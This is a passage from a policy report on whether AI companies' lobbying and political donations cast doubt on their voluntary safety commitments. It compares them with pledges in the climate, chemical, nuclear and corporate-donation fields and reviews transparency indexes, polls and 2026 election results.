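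Meta also seems to want good relations with whichever party is in power. VandeHei and Allen wrote just before the midterms that it was trying to improve its relations with Democrats, who were likely to win the House. This is common among large companies and doesn't indicate whether Meta would stop work on a dangerous model.

### Elon Musk and xAI

Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has given far more to political campaigns than anyone else discussed here, but almost none of that money concerned AI rules. He spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help elect Donald Trump, through a group that campaigned on subjects such as immigration, government spending and free speech.

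Musk's political giving was a poor predictor of his position on AI safety law. In August 2024, while he was funding Trump's campaign, Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047. OpenAI, which had given nothing to any campaign, opposed the bill. Musk's support took only one post, and he may have enjoyed endorsing a bill that his rivals disliked. Still, he publicly supported legal duties that would have applied to his own company.

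More recently, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that xAI and the US Justice Department had sued Colorado, arguing that its AI law was unconstitutional. That law, which Colorado replaced in May, mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The lawsuit shows that xAI is willing to fight state regulation, but it has little bearing on whether xAI will keep its promise to test for catastrophic risks, because it did not challenge a requirement to do such testing.

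## What happened when companies in other industries lobbied against their own pledges?

AI developers have had to keep few of their most expensive promises so far, but companies in older industries have made voluntary pledges for decades while lobbying on the same subjects. Campaign Legal Center says that the AI industry's political spending follows the example of the oil and drug industries. If the comparison holds, an outsider might expect a developer to break a promise that it lobbies against.

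There is limited evidence for the popular expectation that companies lobbying against their own pledges are worse at keeping them. Researchers have found that many voluntary pledges changed little, and that many of the companies making them also spent heavily on politics. But they have seldom compared companies that made the same pledge to see whether those that lobbied against it were worse at keeping it.

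### Net-zero pledges and InfluenceMap's scores

A company with a net-zero pledge promises to cut its greenhouse gas emissions, usually by around 2050, and to offset whatever remains. Oil companies, carmakers and electricity companies have made such pledges, and some have lobbied against rules that would force emissions down.

InfluenceMap, a climate think tank in London, compares companies' climate pledges with their lobbying. Its platform, described in *LobbyMap Methodology*, scores companies and their industry associations on how they try to influence climate policy. In November 2023, InfluenceMap published an assessment of 293 of the world's largest companies. It considered a company at risk of "net zero greenwash" if the company had a net-zero or similar target but did not sufficiently support the policies needed to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement. According to Trellis,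 58% of the companies with targets fell into this group.

InfluenceMap's test compares a company's target with its lobbying and leaves out its emissions, so a company could fail the test and still be on schedule to meet its target. It could also fail by supporting climate policy too weakly, without opposing any particular rule. The test therefore doesn't support the headline of DeSmog's *More than Half of World's Largest Companies' Net Zero Pledges Are False* (2023), which presented the results as a finding that the pledges were false promises.

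The cases vary in how directly the lobbying conflicted with the pledge. The Hill's *Many corporations promote 'net zero' while lobbying for weaker climate action* reports that Chevron spent nearly $10 million on lobbying in California in 2023. One bill it opposed would have made state pension funds sell their shares in the 200 largest fossil fuel companies, but would not have required Chevron to cut its emissions. Chevron also tried to weaken US emission standards for cars, which relate more closely to its pledge but apply to carmakers. Duke Energy, an American electricity company, more clearly acted against its pledge by lobbying against the Biden administration's new emission rules and investing heavily in new fossil fuels.

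### Measuring lobbying for and against climate policy

InfluenceMap covers a few hundred companies. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2026) covers a larger sample, using the quarterly lobbying reports of US-listed companies from 2001 to 2025. Of 288,596 reports, it selected the 28,290 that mentioned climate bills or used climate-related terms. Because companies don't report spending by issue, it divided each report's total among the issues listed. If a company spent $400,000 on four issues and one was climate, $100,000 counted as climate lobbying.

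The researchers then had to work out which side each company was on, since most lobbying reports don't show this. They looked at the personal political donations of the company's executives, or of the lobbyists it hired. If these people gave mostly to Republicans, the researchers classed the company's climate lobbying as probably against climate policy, and if they gave mostly to Democrats, as probably in favour. The method is rough, since an executive may donate to Republicans because of their tax policies and still want subsidies for wind power. But the results agreed with InfluenceMap's scores, with companies' answers to an investor survey, and with the minority of lobbying reports whose wording revealed a position.

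Companies that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year against climate policy and $195,000 a year for it. Oil and gas companies spent the most against it, about $262 million over the whole period, followed by electricity and other utilities at $251 million. Utilities also spent the most in favour. They differed largely because of their energy sources. Those that relied on coal and gas lobbied more against climate policy, and those that relied on nuclear power lobbied more for it.

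So companies tended to lobby for whatever suited their existing business, including companies with good records. Holder reports in *How climate policy trailblazers are 'getting off the sidelines'* that InfluenceMap named IKEA, Unilever and the Spanish electricity company Iberdrola among the 27 strongest corporate supporters of ambitious climate policy. They may well keep their climate pledges. But Leippold and colleagues found that companies lobbying for climate policy also had more green innovation to sell, so their support, like DuPont's, is weak evidence because it suited their business.

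### Did companies that lobbied against climate policy cut emissions less?

Leippold and colleagues suggest that a company that expects its lobbying to delay a rule has less reason to prepare for it, so it may put off cutting emissions or even increase them. They offer this as a possible mechanism, but their main results are about which companies lobby and how investors respond.

An earlier version of the paper, Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024), found that the companies lobbying most against climate policy went on to have more climate-related incidents. But those companies also had more carbon-intensive businesses. A utility that burns coal has more to lose from climate rules than one that runs nuclear plants, so it lobbies harder. It would probably also have more incidents and find emissions harder to cut even if it had never lobbied. To separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of the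 business itself, a researcher would need to compare utilities with similar power plants and similar pledges, only some of which had lobbied against the rules.

Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied whether the pledges themselves made a difference. Companies adopted net-zero targets in different years, so the researchers matched those that had adopted a target with similar ones that had not, and compared how each group's emissions changed before and after adoption (a difference-in-differences design). They found little evidence of large or immediate cuts. According to LSE's summary of the study, *Corporate net zero targets*, the emissions estimates were consistent with gradual reductions, and some of the more demanding management practices improved around the time of adoption, so the targets weren't purely empty promises.

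Together, these studies suggest that net-zero targets have not produced dramatic changes so far, and that the companies that would find the targets hardest to meet tend to lobby against climate policy. It is still unclear whether lobbying helps predict a company's future emissions once its power plants and oil fields are taken into account.

Lobbying can also do far more damage than a broken pledge. The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped US emissions. Leippold and colleagues cite Meng and Rode's estimate that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. A company that helped defeat the bill could have kept its own pledge while its competitors went on emitting without a limit.

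### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry provides a better measure of whether companies kept a safety promise, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987.

The chemical industry was deeply unpopular by the end of the 1980s. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless company's accidents also hurt careful ones. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it.

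The code covered more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to preparing for emergencies, but did not specify how much pollution companies should cut. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled nobody for this during the programme's first decade.

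The same association lobbied for the industry. Its founders set it up to protect members from harmful regulation, and it remained strongly committed to preventing outside intervention. Responsible Care was therefore both a safety programme and part of a defence against new laws, as in the theory of self-regulation that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett later set out.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions reports from 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, because the reported chemicals include both food colouring and gases that armies have used as weapons. They calculated how much a factory of a given size making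 a given type of product would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

Companies that polluted more than others making similar products were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members improved no faster than non-members after joining, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. King and Lenox were cautious about the finding of slower improvement. When they looked only at how each company's performance changed as it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because so few companies did either during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

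King and Lenox explain how such a code can attract poor performers. If all members can advertise their membership and outsiders can't check how each one performs, a dirty company gains more from joining than a clean one, because it has more to hide. They call this a "smoke screen". The same could happen with joint AI pledges, since careful and careless developers appear on the same list of signatories.

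The programme covered accidents as well as emissions. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the cost of accidents to the American chemical industry at between $3 billion and $5 billion a year. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its staff, so a company has much stronger reasons of its own to prevent accidents than to reduce routine pollution. King and Lenox accepted that members might have made more progress on parts of the code that their study did not measure.

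### Industries that did better

The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the decade that King and Lenox studied, while its trade association continued to resist outside intervention. An industry can therefore improve while fighting regulation. The improvement can't be credited to Responsible Care, since companies outside the programme improved at least as fast. The compulsory emissions reports may have helped, because anyone could look up what a nearby factory was releasing.

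American nuclear power companies had their own code, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). King and Lenox describe research by Joseph Rees, who found that INPO had been very successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO inspected plants and was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that could shut a plant down. INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a member. Each time, the commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

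Nuclear companies also had the advantage of being fewer than chemical companies, and regulation limited competition, so a company that spent more on safety didn't have to worry much about losing customers to a cheaper rival. INPO's success is weak evidence about lobbying in general, but it suggests that political activity matters most when it targets the regulator that makes a voluntary code work. If nuclear companies had persuaded Congress to take away the commission's power to close plants, they would have weakened INPO too, even if its code had stayed the same.

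*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's research review from the Tuck School of Business, lists similar conditions for success: a threat from government or campaigners, and a clear and impartial check on compliance, often by a third party. The chemical industry eventually accepted the second condition and made outside certification a requirement of Responsible Care.

### Donations after January 6

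In the weeks after a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, many large companies promised to change their political giving. Their PACs had donated to some of the 147 Republican members of Congress who voted that day against certifying Joe Biden's election. The companies said they would stop giving to these objectors, or would pause all donations while they reviewed their policies. Because the promises were about political spending itself, anyone can check them against FEC filings.

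*Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?* (Li and DiSalvo, 2022) examines 280 Fortune 500 companies whose PACs had given to members of Congress who later objected to certifying the 2020 presidential election. Thirty-six companies promised to stop giving to the objectors specifically, and 87 announced a pause in all federal donations. The other 157 either did not respond to CNN's survey or said they would change nothing.

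To explain the differences, Li and DiSalvo estimated the politics of the people each company depended on. They used past donations by its PAC and employees, and whether its Twitter followers were more likely to follow Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, or Ted Cruz, a Republican one. Companies with more Democratic-leaning employees and followers were more likely to promise to boycott the objectors. Those measures did not predict which companies would announce a general pause, which was a vaguer and safer choice.

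The specific promises also lasted longer, at least at first. Nearly all of the 36 companies withheld donations from objectors through September 2021, and Li and DiSalvo found no systematic attempt to get around the promise through other committees or employees' donations. The companies that had announced a general pause resumed giving to objectors in the second quarter.

Homroy and Gangopadhyay (2026) followed a slightly different group in *Political polarization and corporate political advocacy*. The watchdog CREW followed a larger group for more than four years and published its final count in *Corporate America has largely abandoned its post-January 6 promises on democracy*.

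| Source | Companies | Followed until | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and DiSalvo | 36 that promised to stop giving to objectors | September 2021 | Nearly all kept the promise |
| Li and DiSalvo | 87 that paused all donations | September 2021 | Gradually resumed, including to objectors |
| Homroy and Gangopadhyay | 118 that announced either kind of pause | Twelve months after the announcement | 81 resumed PAC donations |
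| CREW | Nearly 250 that made some pledge about political giving | 2025 | 15 kept their pledges |

These counts measure different things. Many companies had promised only a pause, so resuming donations did not always break a promise. CREW applied a stricter standard by counting donations to election deniers who entered Congress later as well as to the original objectors. Even so, CREW's total makes Li and DiSalvo's early result look fragile. If CREW's list included all 36 companies that had promised a specific boycott, then four years later at least 21 of them had lapsed by CREW's standard.

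*For Reputation's Sake* (Cohen 2025) found the same decline with a more formal method. It compared Fortune 500 companies' donations to objectors with their donations to other members of Congress, before and after the attack. Donations to objectors fell sharply, but the loss shrank over the 2022 and 2024 elections. Companies that had made a pledge cut their donations the most, so a pledge was some evidence of what a company would do. But most large companies cut back somewhat, including many that had made no pledge.

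The companies that resumed donations soonest tended to be the ones that needed something from the government. Homroy and Gangopadhyay estimated each company's political risk from how its managers talked about politics on calls with investors. Among companies operating in politically divided states, those with high political risk were more likely than those with low risk to resume donations within a year. *Contributions as Usual*, a preprint that also follows Fortune 500 companies' PACs, found that larger government contractors were less likely to withhold donations from objectors.

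Companies that pledged to pause donations also benefited commercially. Homroy and Gangopadhyay found that their average sales rose by 2.6% over the three quarters after the announcement. Companies could get much of this benefit in the first months, when customers were paying attention, and then quietly resume donations.

### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. Since 1997 the group had said that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In the new statement, 181 chief executives promised to deliver value to all their stakeholders, including employees, customers, suppliers and communities.

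Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, looked for signs that the companies had meant their pledge. They collected more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that had joined the original statement, and examined the two years that followed. They reasoned that a company planning to treat its employees or suppliers differently would probably change its governance guidelines, bylaws or director pay. They found almost no such changes. Most of the companies that updated their guidelines kept a commitment to put shareholders first, and none tied directors' pay to the interests of other groups.

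Shareholders submitted more than 40 proposals asking signatories of the Business Roundtable's statement how they would put it into practice. All 26 companies whose responses Bebchuk and Tallarita analysed opposed these proposals, and most said that joining the statement did not require them to change anything. Meanwhile, the Business Roundtable lobbied to make it harder for shareholders to submit proposals, one of the few ways outsiders could press its members to keep their promise.

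Companies can treat people better without rewriting their bylaws, and some signatories may have said that nothing needed to change because they already behaved well. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) tests both possibilities by comparing the conduct of 141 signatories with that of other public companies, weighted to match the signatories in size and industry. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have broken a federal law or regulation in a given year. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. None of these gaps narrowed after the companies signed.

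Signatories also spent an estimated 4.4 times as much on lobbying as the control group, though the difference was much smaller when Raghunandan and Rajgopal left out companies that had done no lobbying. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that the same companies spent heavily on politics and performed poorly on a pledge. The evidence connecting the two is still not very strong, because the lobbying covered every subject from taxes to trade, and the researchers did not test whether the signatories that lobbied most also had the most violations. They suggest that companies may have signed to distract regulators, but acknowledge that they couldn't test this.

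*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) is more favourable. It argues that signing the statement was a credible signal, because a chief executive who signed and then behaved badly risked public embarrassment, and that risk was higher for executives who didn't share the statement's values. The signatories' companies had higher scores on commercial ratings of social and environmental performance, and their scores for the treatment of employees and communities improved further after the signing. They were also slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

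The disagreement is mostly about the ratings. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies scored signatories higher, but they had shown in earlier research that these ratings rise with the amount a company discloses about itself and are unrelated to its violations or emissions. If that is right, Dammann and Lawrence's main result may show only that companies that sign public statements also publish many others. The withdrawals from Russia are harder to dismiss, since leaving a market costs money, but the difference was small. Federal violations are probably the better measure, although even they depend on which companies inspectors choose to visit, and two years may be too short for a large company to change.

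### What carries over to AI

AI developers' safety frameworks share the main weakness of Responsible Care, which is that companies set their own targets and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Developers can also revise their frameworks as easily as companies can end a pause in donations. Given these similarities, the record of other industries is a reason to have modest expectations of any voluntary AI pledge, even before considering the developer's politics.

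In the January 6 cases, companies that named the people they would stop funding withheld donations longer than those that promised to reconsider, which suggests that the wording of a promise matters. By analogy, outsiders can more easily hold an AI developer to a promise that names a test, a threshold and a consequence than to a promise to act "as appropriate". The cases also show the risk of judging too early. Nearly every company was keeping its promise after nine months, but the record looked very different after four years.

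Developers resemble the companies that resumed donations soonest. They want government contracts, export licences and access to electricity, and they expect new regulation, so they have reasons to avoid a quarrel with whoever is in power. They don't always give way, as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department showed. However, Li and DiSalvo found that employees and customers influenced which companies made firm promises. Similarly, staff objections at OpenAI helped to end Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future.

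It is less clear whether having only a few AI developers makes self-regulation more likely to work. King and Lenox thought having few companies was one reason it worked in nuclear power, because a few companies can watch each other more easily than 1,500 can, and each has more to lose if one of them causes a disaster. But nuclear companies had little competition, whereas AI developers are racing to release better models. Until a regulator can impose the same delay on all of them, AI developers may behave more like chemical companies than nuclear ones. Their small number also rules out most of the methods researchers used to study the other industries, because a statistical comparison of five or six companies would be unreliable.

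Outsiders also have much less information about AI than about chemical factories. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report their emissions, and they warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". They concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and punish it. For AI, the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could provide some of that information, and a government power to block models could provide the punishment. Lobbying against either one would cast more doubt on a company's safety commitments than lobbying against AI regulation in general, for the same reason that an attack on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have undermined INPO.

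Leippold and colleagues' method for telling which side a company is on would not work for AI. It works for climate because Republicans and Democrats vote so differently on it. On AI, both of the main super PAC networks support candidates from both parties, and Elon Musk's donations to Republicans did not reveal his support for SB 1047. Developers' letters, testimony and draft bills are better evidence of their positions.

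The harms also differ. Pollution and carbon emissions build up over years, so a company that falls behind can catch up, and researchers can measure its average progress. A developer may have to act on the most important AI promises, such as withholding a dangerous model, only once or twice. It could build an excellent record by publishing every report and running every test for years before facing the decision that most worried outsiders.

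## What do studies show about political disclosure and public trust?

Chevron and Duke Energy both had climate pledges and lobbied against climate rules, yet they were fairly open about their political spending, scoring 91.4% and 84.3% on the best-known measure of corporate political transparency in the United States. Those scores are no evidence that either company will keep its pledge. Some AI developers already have very high scores, which people could easily misread as evidence that they will keep their safety commitments.

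### How the CPA-Zicklin Index works

The CPA-Zicklin Index measures companies' political disclosure and accountability. Bruce Freed's Center for Political Accountability publishes it with a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2025) covers 494 companies in the S&P 500 and another 489 in the Russell 1000, a longer list of large companies traded on American stock exchanges.

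Analysts read each company's website and answer 24 questions about it. Some cover whether the company names the candidates, super PACs, trade associations and nonprofits it pays, and how much each received. Others cover who approves the spending, whether the board reviews it, and whether a reader can find the policy within three clicks of the home page. A "yes" earns full marks and a "partial" earns half. The Center converts the total, out of a maximum of 70 points, to a percentage. The three questions worth the most, at six points each, concern payments to trade associations, payments to 501(c)(4)s and other tax-exempt groups, and whether the company has a detailed written policy.

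A company can earn the same marks by banning a type of spending as by disclosing it. It gets all six points for 501(c)(4) groups if it either lists every payment or forbids the groups to use its money for elections. That is reasonable in an index of election spending, since a company that spends nothing has nothing to report, but a company with a high score may have disclosed very little. Jabil, an electronics manufacturer, scored 94.3% almost entirely through bans, although the analysts found no board committee that reviews its policy and no statement about how it makes sure the policy is followed.

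The average for the S&P 500 was 60.4% in 2025, up from 39.8% in 2015. Among the 318 companies that stayed in the S&P 500 throughout, the average rose from 43.2% to 70.5%, so changes in membership don't fully explain the improvement. The other Russell 1000 companies averaged 18.0%.

Gifts to 501(c)(4)s are still the biggest gap in disclosure. Half of S&P 500 companies and 92.6% of the other Russell 1000 companies neither restrict these gifts nor disclose anything about them.

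### Where the AI companies stand

| Company | Score | Payments to trade associations and nonprofits | Board committee approves political spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 97.1% | Restricts their use for elections | No |
| Meta | 97.1% | Restricts their use for elections | No |
| Microsoft | 85.7% | Publishes them | No |
| Amazon | 82.9% | Publishes some details | No |
| Nvidia | 64.3% | Restricts their use for elections | No |
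| Palantir | 0% | Neither publishes nor restricts them | No |

Alphabet and Meta each lost only two points, for having no public policy that requires a board committee to approve political spending. Microsoft lost ten, four of them for not disclosing what it spends on ballot measures.

Microsoft nevertheless discloses more than Alphabet and Meta about its payments to outside groups. It earned its points on trade associations and nonprofits by publishing those payments, while Alphabet and Meta earned theirs by restricting how the groups may use the money. This difference matters for AI safety because the restrictions apply only to elections. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, lobbied against the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315, and it could do so on their behalf without breaking the restrictions.

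Meta's 97.1% score on the index is compatible with the $65 million it set aside for state super PACs, because companies score higher for reporting such gifts, regardless of the gifts' size or the recipients' goals.

Some companies cited their good scores on the Center for Political Accountability's transparency index when opposing shareholder proposals that asked them to disclose their lobbying or to report on whether their political spending matched their values. The Center responded that the index doesn't cover lobbying or measure whether a company's spending is consistent with its stated values.

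### OpenAI and Anthropic after a share listing

OpenAI and Anthropic have no scores because the index covers only publicly traded companies. xAI, now owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, was not in the 2025 edition either.

Campaign Legal Center reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion and were moving towards listing their shares. At that size, they would rank among the largest companies in either stock index once they met the entry rules. The 2025 edition used company lists from April and June of that year. If the 2027 edition follows the same timetable, it could include the first score for a developer that lists its shares in late 2026.

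Congress has stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from requiring companies to publish their political gifts, so a stock market listing would not by itself make a developer do so. But it would let shareholders put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Proposals on political spending won 42% support on average in 2026, compared with 27.9% for all shareholder proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026). Most such proposals are advisory, but a company may prefer to negotiate rather than be seen resisting a large minority of its owners.

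Shareholders are also losing some of this power. The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that filings of social, environmental and workforce proposals fell by more than 30% that year. The SEC had also stepped back from advising companies on which proposals they could leave off the ballot. Six companies then excluded political disclosure proposals on their own authority, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season*. One of them settled a shareholder's lawsuit by agreeing to carry out part of the proposal. Another company announced an exclusion, reversed it, and then largely adopted the proposal before its meeting.

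Shareholders' influence over AI developers will also depend on how many votes founders and early investors keep. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so other shareholders cannot win a vote without his support.

OpenAI could probably score above 90% on the index while disclosing little. It says it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It could earn most of the points, as Jabil did, by banning such gifts in writing and telling trade associations and nonprofits not to use its money for elections. The index counts only money from the company's own treasury, so Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future would not lower the score. OpenAI's support for SB 3444, the Illinois bill that offered developers protection from lawsuits, would not lower it either.

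Anthropic could do equally well. Its grants to Public First Action exclude election spending, and a general policy with the same restriction would earn full marks for 501(c)(4) gifts. But such a grant can still free the recipient's other money for elections, and the index cannot measure this.

### Does disclosure follow pressure or good conduct?

The available data suggest that pressure explains much of companies' political disclosure, so a high disclosure score is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would be if only well-behaved companies chose to disclose.

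Since 2004, shareholders have formally asked 243 of the 494 S&P 500 companies to disclose their political spending. The 156 that reached an agreement now average 79.0%, and the 87 that did not average 65.1%. The 251 companies that shareholders never approached average 47.1%.

Company size probably explains part of the last gap. The companies that shareholders never approached are worth $64 billion on average, compared with more than $160 billion for each of the other two groups, and larger companies tend to score higher. The Center says the link with shareholder pressure remains after it allows for size. Size is less likely to explain the 14-point gap between the two groups that shareholders approached, because those companies are about equally large. An agreement may have caused the extra disclosure, but companies that already intended to disclose more may also have been more willing to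 sign.

Some of the fastest improvements in disclosure followed shareholder pressure, but others didn't. Dollar Tree rose from 2.9% to 82.9% in a year, and Global Payments from 11.4% to 67.1%, both after an approach from the activist shareholder John Chevedden. Workday and the chipmaker Micron improved almost as much with no such approach on record. Five companies that had signed disclosure agreements disclosed none of their 2024 political spending.

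Scandals, like shareholders, can push companies to disclose their political spending. The Fulcrum, reporting on an earlier edition of the index, attributed some of the rise in disclosure to companies trying to repair their reputations after a public backlash. Mondaq notes that demand for disclosure also grew after the January 6 attack.

The most striking case is FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company that admitted in 2021 to paying a state politician millions of dollars through a 501(c)(4) in return for favourable legislation. It now scores 94.3% for political transparency and is one of only four S&P 500 companies that the Center recognises for following its stricter model policy. FirstEnergy may well have reformed, but it has one of the worst past records despite its high transparency score.

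### How investors react to hidden spending

Political spending that a company hides might reveal more than the spending it discloses. Researchers can study hidden spending only when somebody leaks it, and studies of two such leaks found opposite results.

*Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity* (Werner, 2017) studies how investors reacted to an accidental disclosure of companies' gifts to a Republican nonprofit. It uses an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price with what the stock market's movement that day would normally predict. If the market rises 1% and a share that usually matches it rises 1.5%, the extra half a percentage point is the abnormal return, which researchers treat as investors' reaction to that day's news about the company.

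Werner found that the companies' abnormal returns were positive on average. Investors apparently thought the gifts, or the political connections they revealed, were good for profits. Werner also found larger gains in heavily regulated industries, where a company has more to win from friendly politicians.

*Reexamining investor reaction to covert corporate political activity* (Minefee, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) applied the same design to a different leak. A whistleblower revealed the corporate sponsors of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which companies and mostly conservative state legislators draft model bills. This time the average abnormal return was negative. *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replication studies, records the outcome as "mixed".

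The second study doesn't show that the first was wrong, because the two leaks differed in several ways. The first concerned gifts linked to the Republican Governors Association, which helps elect governors, and the second concerned ALEC, which writes legislation. Campaigns were also urging companies to leave ALEC, so investors may have expected boycotts. Each study covers many companies but only one leak, so anything unusual about that leak or the days around it could have affected all the companies together.

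Investors' reactions are also a poor guide to whether a company will keep its promises. Suppose a listed AI developer turned out to have secretly funded opponents of a safety law, and its shares rose. Investors would be betting that weaker rules meant higher profits, perhaps because they expected the developer to cut back on safety if it could. That rise would be a reason to trust the developer less. If the shares fell, investors might just be worried about losing customers.

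Interviewed in Blumberg's *Companies Take Risks When Making Secret Political Contributions*, Werner said companies shouldn't assume that covert spending will stay covert. The article suggests they consider lobbying directly or through trade associations, which people regard as more above board. Direct lobbying would leave outsiders better informed, since an association's reports don't show what each member wanted.

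### What companies do after a backlash

*Into the Dark*, by McDonnell and Werner, examines how companies' political activity changes after activists call a boycott. The companies' PACs cut their campaign contributions significantly, while their chief executives gave more of their own money to campaigns and the companies spent more on lobbying. McDonnell and Werner interpret this as a move to more covert forms of influence.

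"Covert" is a little strong, since executives' campaign gifts and federal lobbying totals are public. But neither clearly shows the company's position. The finding is another reason to count executives' large personal gifts when judging a developer.

In the foreword to the index, the law professor John Coates makes the apparently contrary point that companies tend to combine different forms of political activity rather than choose between them, so one with a PAC is more likely to employ lobbyists and fund politically active trade groups. Both claims can be true, since the companies most active in one channel may be the most active in all of them and still move money between channels when people start watching.

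Companies may also be less afraid of a backlash than they used to be. Public Citizen counted more than $500 million in direct corporate election spending in the 2026 cycle before the general election season began. *The Corporate Spending Surge* (Weissman, 2026) puts this at more than a third of all such spending since the Supreme Court allowed it in 2010. Weissman thinks large companies had held back because they feared angering candidates and customers. If that fear has weakened, disclosure will restrain them less, though outsiders will still learn what they spent.

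### How people judge a company that contradicts itself

Psychologists and marketing researchers have run experiments on hypocrisy that are relevant to AI developers, although the two described here did not involve political spending.

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, gave participants a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. Participants thought the company more hypocritical when they read the statement before the report than after it. In either order, the inconsistency made the company seem hypocritical enough that publishing a statement could backfire.

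Most AI developers made their safety promises before the large political donations of 2025 and 2026, the order that produced the harsher judgement. If the result carries over, OpenAI may have lost more trust over Leading the Future than if it had never promised anything. That would be unfortunate, because companies would lose trust for making promises as well as for undermining them.

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) examined how people judge individuals, and found that they judged someone who condemned a behaviour and secretly engaged in it more harshly than someone who simply lied about it. But people did not think badly of those who admitted to the behaviour they condemned. The researchers concluded that people dislike hypocrites mainly for giving a false impression of their own conduct.

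By analogy, a developer might keep more of the public's trust if it said, "We will test our models, but we oppose this law, and here is why." This openness would also help outsiders judge its promises. But the experiments measure what people think of a company, and people may wrongly condemn a developer whose objections to a law are honest, or trust one that hides its lobbying well.

### Polls on AI companies and their election money

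Polls in 2026 found that many Americans disliked both the AI industry and its election money. A poll that Politico published in May found broad public scepticism about AI and cryptocurrency (Politico's report, quoted in Currier, 2026). Politico saw this as a possible problem for candidates who benefited from the two industries' money.

An October poll found that voters in key states saw AI campaign money as more politically toxic than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). AIPAC is a demanding comparison because its spending was already divisive in Democratic primaries. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes a warning that candidates who seek the industry's support do so "at their own peril".

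Neither result shows that political spending made people doubt developers' safety promises. A voter could be sceptical about AI because of jobs or electricity prices, and consider a donation toxic because it came from a very rich industry. That voter might dislike Anthropic's money as much as the Brockmans', although the donors wanted different laws. A better poll would describe a developer's safety promise to all respondents, tell a random half about the developer's political spending, and ask everyone whether they expect the company to keep its promise. The difference between the two halves' answers would measure the effect of learning about the spending.

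Coates writes that nearly 90% of Americans, including large majorities of both parties, think companies should tell their investors how they use investors' money for political influence. This support for disclosure in general may be a poor guide to how many people would read the reports.

### The November 2026 results

Critics of the industry took the midterm results as further evidence of public distrust. According to Stan, Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. This was the most the industry spent on any competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described election night as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

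The election results are weak evidence for that claim. Fortune's tally of the closest races found that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight had lost, so candidates supported by the pro-safeguards network did badly too. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters had many reasons to reject a Republican in 2026. The tally also doesn't measure how many voters knew who had paid for the advertisements.

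The general election also accounted for only a small part of the AI industry's political activity. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on it, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. By mid-July, AI super PACs had already spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets published by WYSU (2026). Even the largest primary fight was hard to interpret, because Alex Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

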